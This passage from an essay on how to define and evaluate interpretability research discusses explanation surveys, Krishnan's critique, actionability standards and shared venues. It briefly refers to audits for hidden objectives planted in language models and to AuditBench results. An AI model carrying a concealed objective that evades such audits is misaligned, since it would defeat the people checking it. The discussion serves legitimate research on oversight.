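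The original hidden-objective audit comes close to the top level of the 2017 scheme, since experts worked on a realistic task with a planted answer. *AuditBench* has no obvious place in the scheme. It had no human auditors, but an AI agent carrying out a whole investigation is very different from a formula that counts rules.

Researchers have cited these levels far more than they have used the top two. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 papers and found few user studies. They also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. About 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. When asked why they had picked a method, 53% said it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29% said rigorous research supported it. The sample is small and may overrepresent people who like explanations, but the results fit those of the survey of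 papers.

They argue that researchers should work on foundations before producing more ad hoc methods. A paper should define what it is trying to explain and for whom, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness, name a real use and evaluate the method there. Automated scores are acceptable if someone has shown that they predict how well people do a particular task. A correct explanation isn't necessarily useful. A heat map may accurately mark a lesion that the radiologist has already found on a mammogram, but give her no information about the diagnosis.

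One objection is that deep learning advanced by trial and error, with theory following later. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see their accuracy scores improve, whereas people who invent explanation methods have no such signal. Their reply seems right, and it is why better tests might help more than better definitions.

They offer counterfactual explanations as a model of clear definition. But as the invented phone-company score showed, the definition doesn't specify which changes count as small, so somebody still has to decide.

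Their proposal applies less to the other two cases. They use "explainability" only for explanations added after training, so the proposal doesn't cover the bail list, a model that was readable from the start. They also exempt research on model internals that aims only at scientific understanding. A team studying how Haiku adds numbers could claim this exemption, but not a team that tells a developer its audit tool will find hidden objectives.

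### Aims instead of interpretability

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. She also argues that people usually want it as a means to some further aim, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying a decision, and that treating interpretability as the problem makes them overlook other ways to reach that aim.

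She also separates causes from justifications. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, repeats her comparison with a person who, when asked "why did you say that?", describes how her neurons are firing. The bail list also gives a cause without a justification, although it is far easier to read. A 22-year-old with two prior offences can see which rule applied to her, but not why a court should jail people for being young.

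Her advice works well for questions about groups. ProPublica compared COMPAS's errors by race without having the formula, and Amsterdam found the bias in Smart Check in a similar way. Her advice also suits the search for hidden objectives, where any method that finds one is good enough. DeepMind's pragmatic approach starts from a similar view.

It works less well for CK, because EU law entitles her to an explanation, which statistics about the score's overall accuracy would not provide.

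Doshi-Velez and Kim anticipated part of Krishnan's argument but drew a different conclusion. They accepted that interpretability serves other aims, and that a well-tested system, such as one that sorts mail by postcode, doesn't need it. But, like Lipton, they thought people need explanations precisely when they can't state their aims completely, for example because nobody can list every way a complex system might fail. If they are right, pursuing the aims directly will miss whatever people forgot to specify, as happened with asthma in the pneumonia data. Krishnan doesn't claim that her case for abandoning the word is decisive.

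Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), including Saphra and Wiegreffe, keep the word "interpretability" in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* but would judge the research by what it lets people do. They call work actionable if its findings lead to decisions that people would not have made otherwise, for purposes outside interpretability. They rate work by how concrete the proposed action is and how well it has been tested. A vague remark that a finding "could inform safety research" would score low on both. They also want researchers to compare interpretability methods with ordinary ones such as prompting and retraining.

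*AuditBench* made that sort of comparison for the hidden-objective audit, and the white-box tools mostly did worse. For the bail score, the standard would require evidence that judges make better decisions when they can read the list. An explanation to CK would meet the standard if it led her to correct an error or to appeal.

Read literally, though, the definition has an odd result for audits. If a thorough audit finds nothing wrong with a model that a company plans to release, the company releases it as planned. The audit has not changed the decision, although people may have good reason to value it.

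"Actionable" also has an older meaning. Researchers on algorithmic recourse, many of whose papers appear at FAccT, call an explanation actionable if it tells a person what she could change to get a different result. A direction for race in a hiring model's activations is actionable in the newer sense because the developer can edit the model, but not in the older sense, because the rejected applicant can't. Orgad and colleagues explain the difference, but a reader who meets the word elsewhere may not know which meaning applies. Not everyone accepts their standard. They cite David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can predict which techniques will be useful.

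### The case for a broad word

Each of these proposals would exclude work that someone finds valuable, which is one reason to leave "interpretability" and even "mechanistic" broad. For example, Karvonen and Marks reduced racial and gender gaps in hiring models with an edit that might be the most useful thing the field has offered employers. It wouldn't count as a mechanistic explanation under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions, because Karvonen and Marks did not trace how the models reached their decisions.

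A broad word also makes it easier for both communities to draw on the same funding. Byron Wallace, who studied racial bias in medical uses of language models, has a grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that also supports Saphra through a programme for technical AI safety research. Wallace and Saphra worked together on the paper about actionability. Funders could support both kinds of research under separate names, but a researcher who can describe her work in terms both communities recognise has more places to apply.

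BlackboxNLP listed mechanistic interpretability first among the topics in its 2025 call for papers, even though Saphra and Wiegreffe had found that the newer community mostly stayed away from NLP conferences. Ayonrinde and Jaburi published their definition at AIES, the ethics conference. Researchers who meet at the same events are more likely to notice when someone has already invented their method. Several groups working on activation patching failed to notice this.

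In 2019, NLP researchers disagreed about whether attention maps count as explanations, partly because some thought an explanation must be faithful by definition. Researchers then distinguished "faithful" explanations from merely "plausible" ones, and both terms are now common. Saphra and Wiegreffe think such disputes are usually settled this way when people argue in shared venues, and that "mechanistic" was different because it had become the name of a group.

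They also warn that a shared label can make two communities look more united than they are while each repeats the other's work. A broad word does little harm in the name of a workshop or grant programme, but it does more when a company reports that it "used interpretability" to check a model, because the reader can't tell whether someone traced a computation, trained a probe or asked the model to explain itself.
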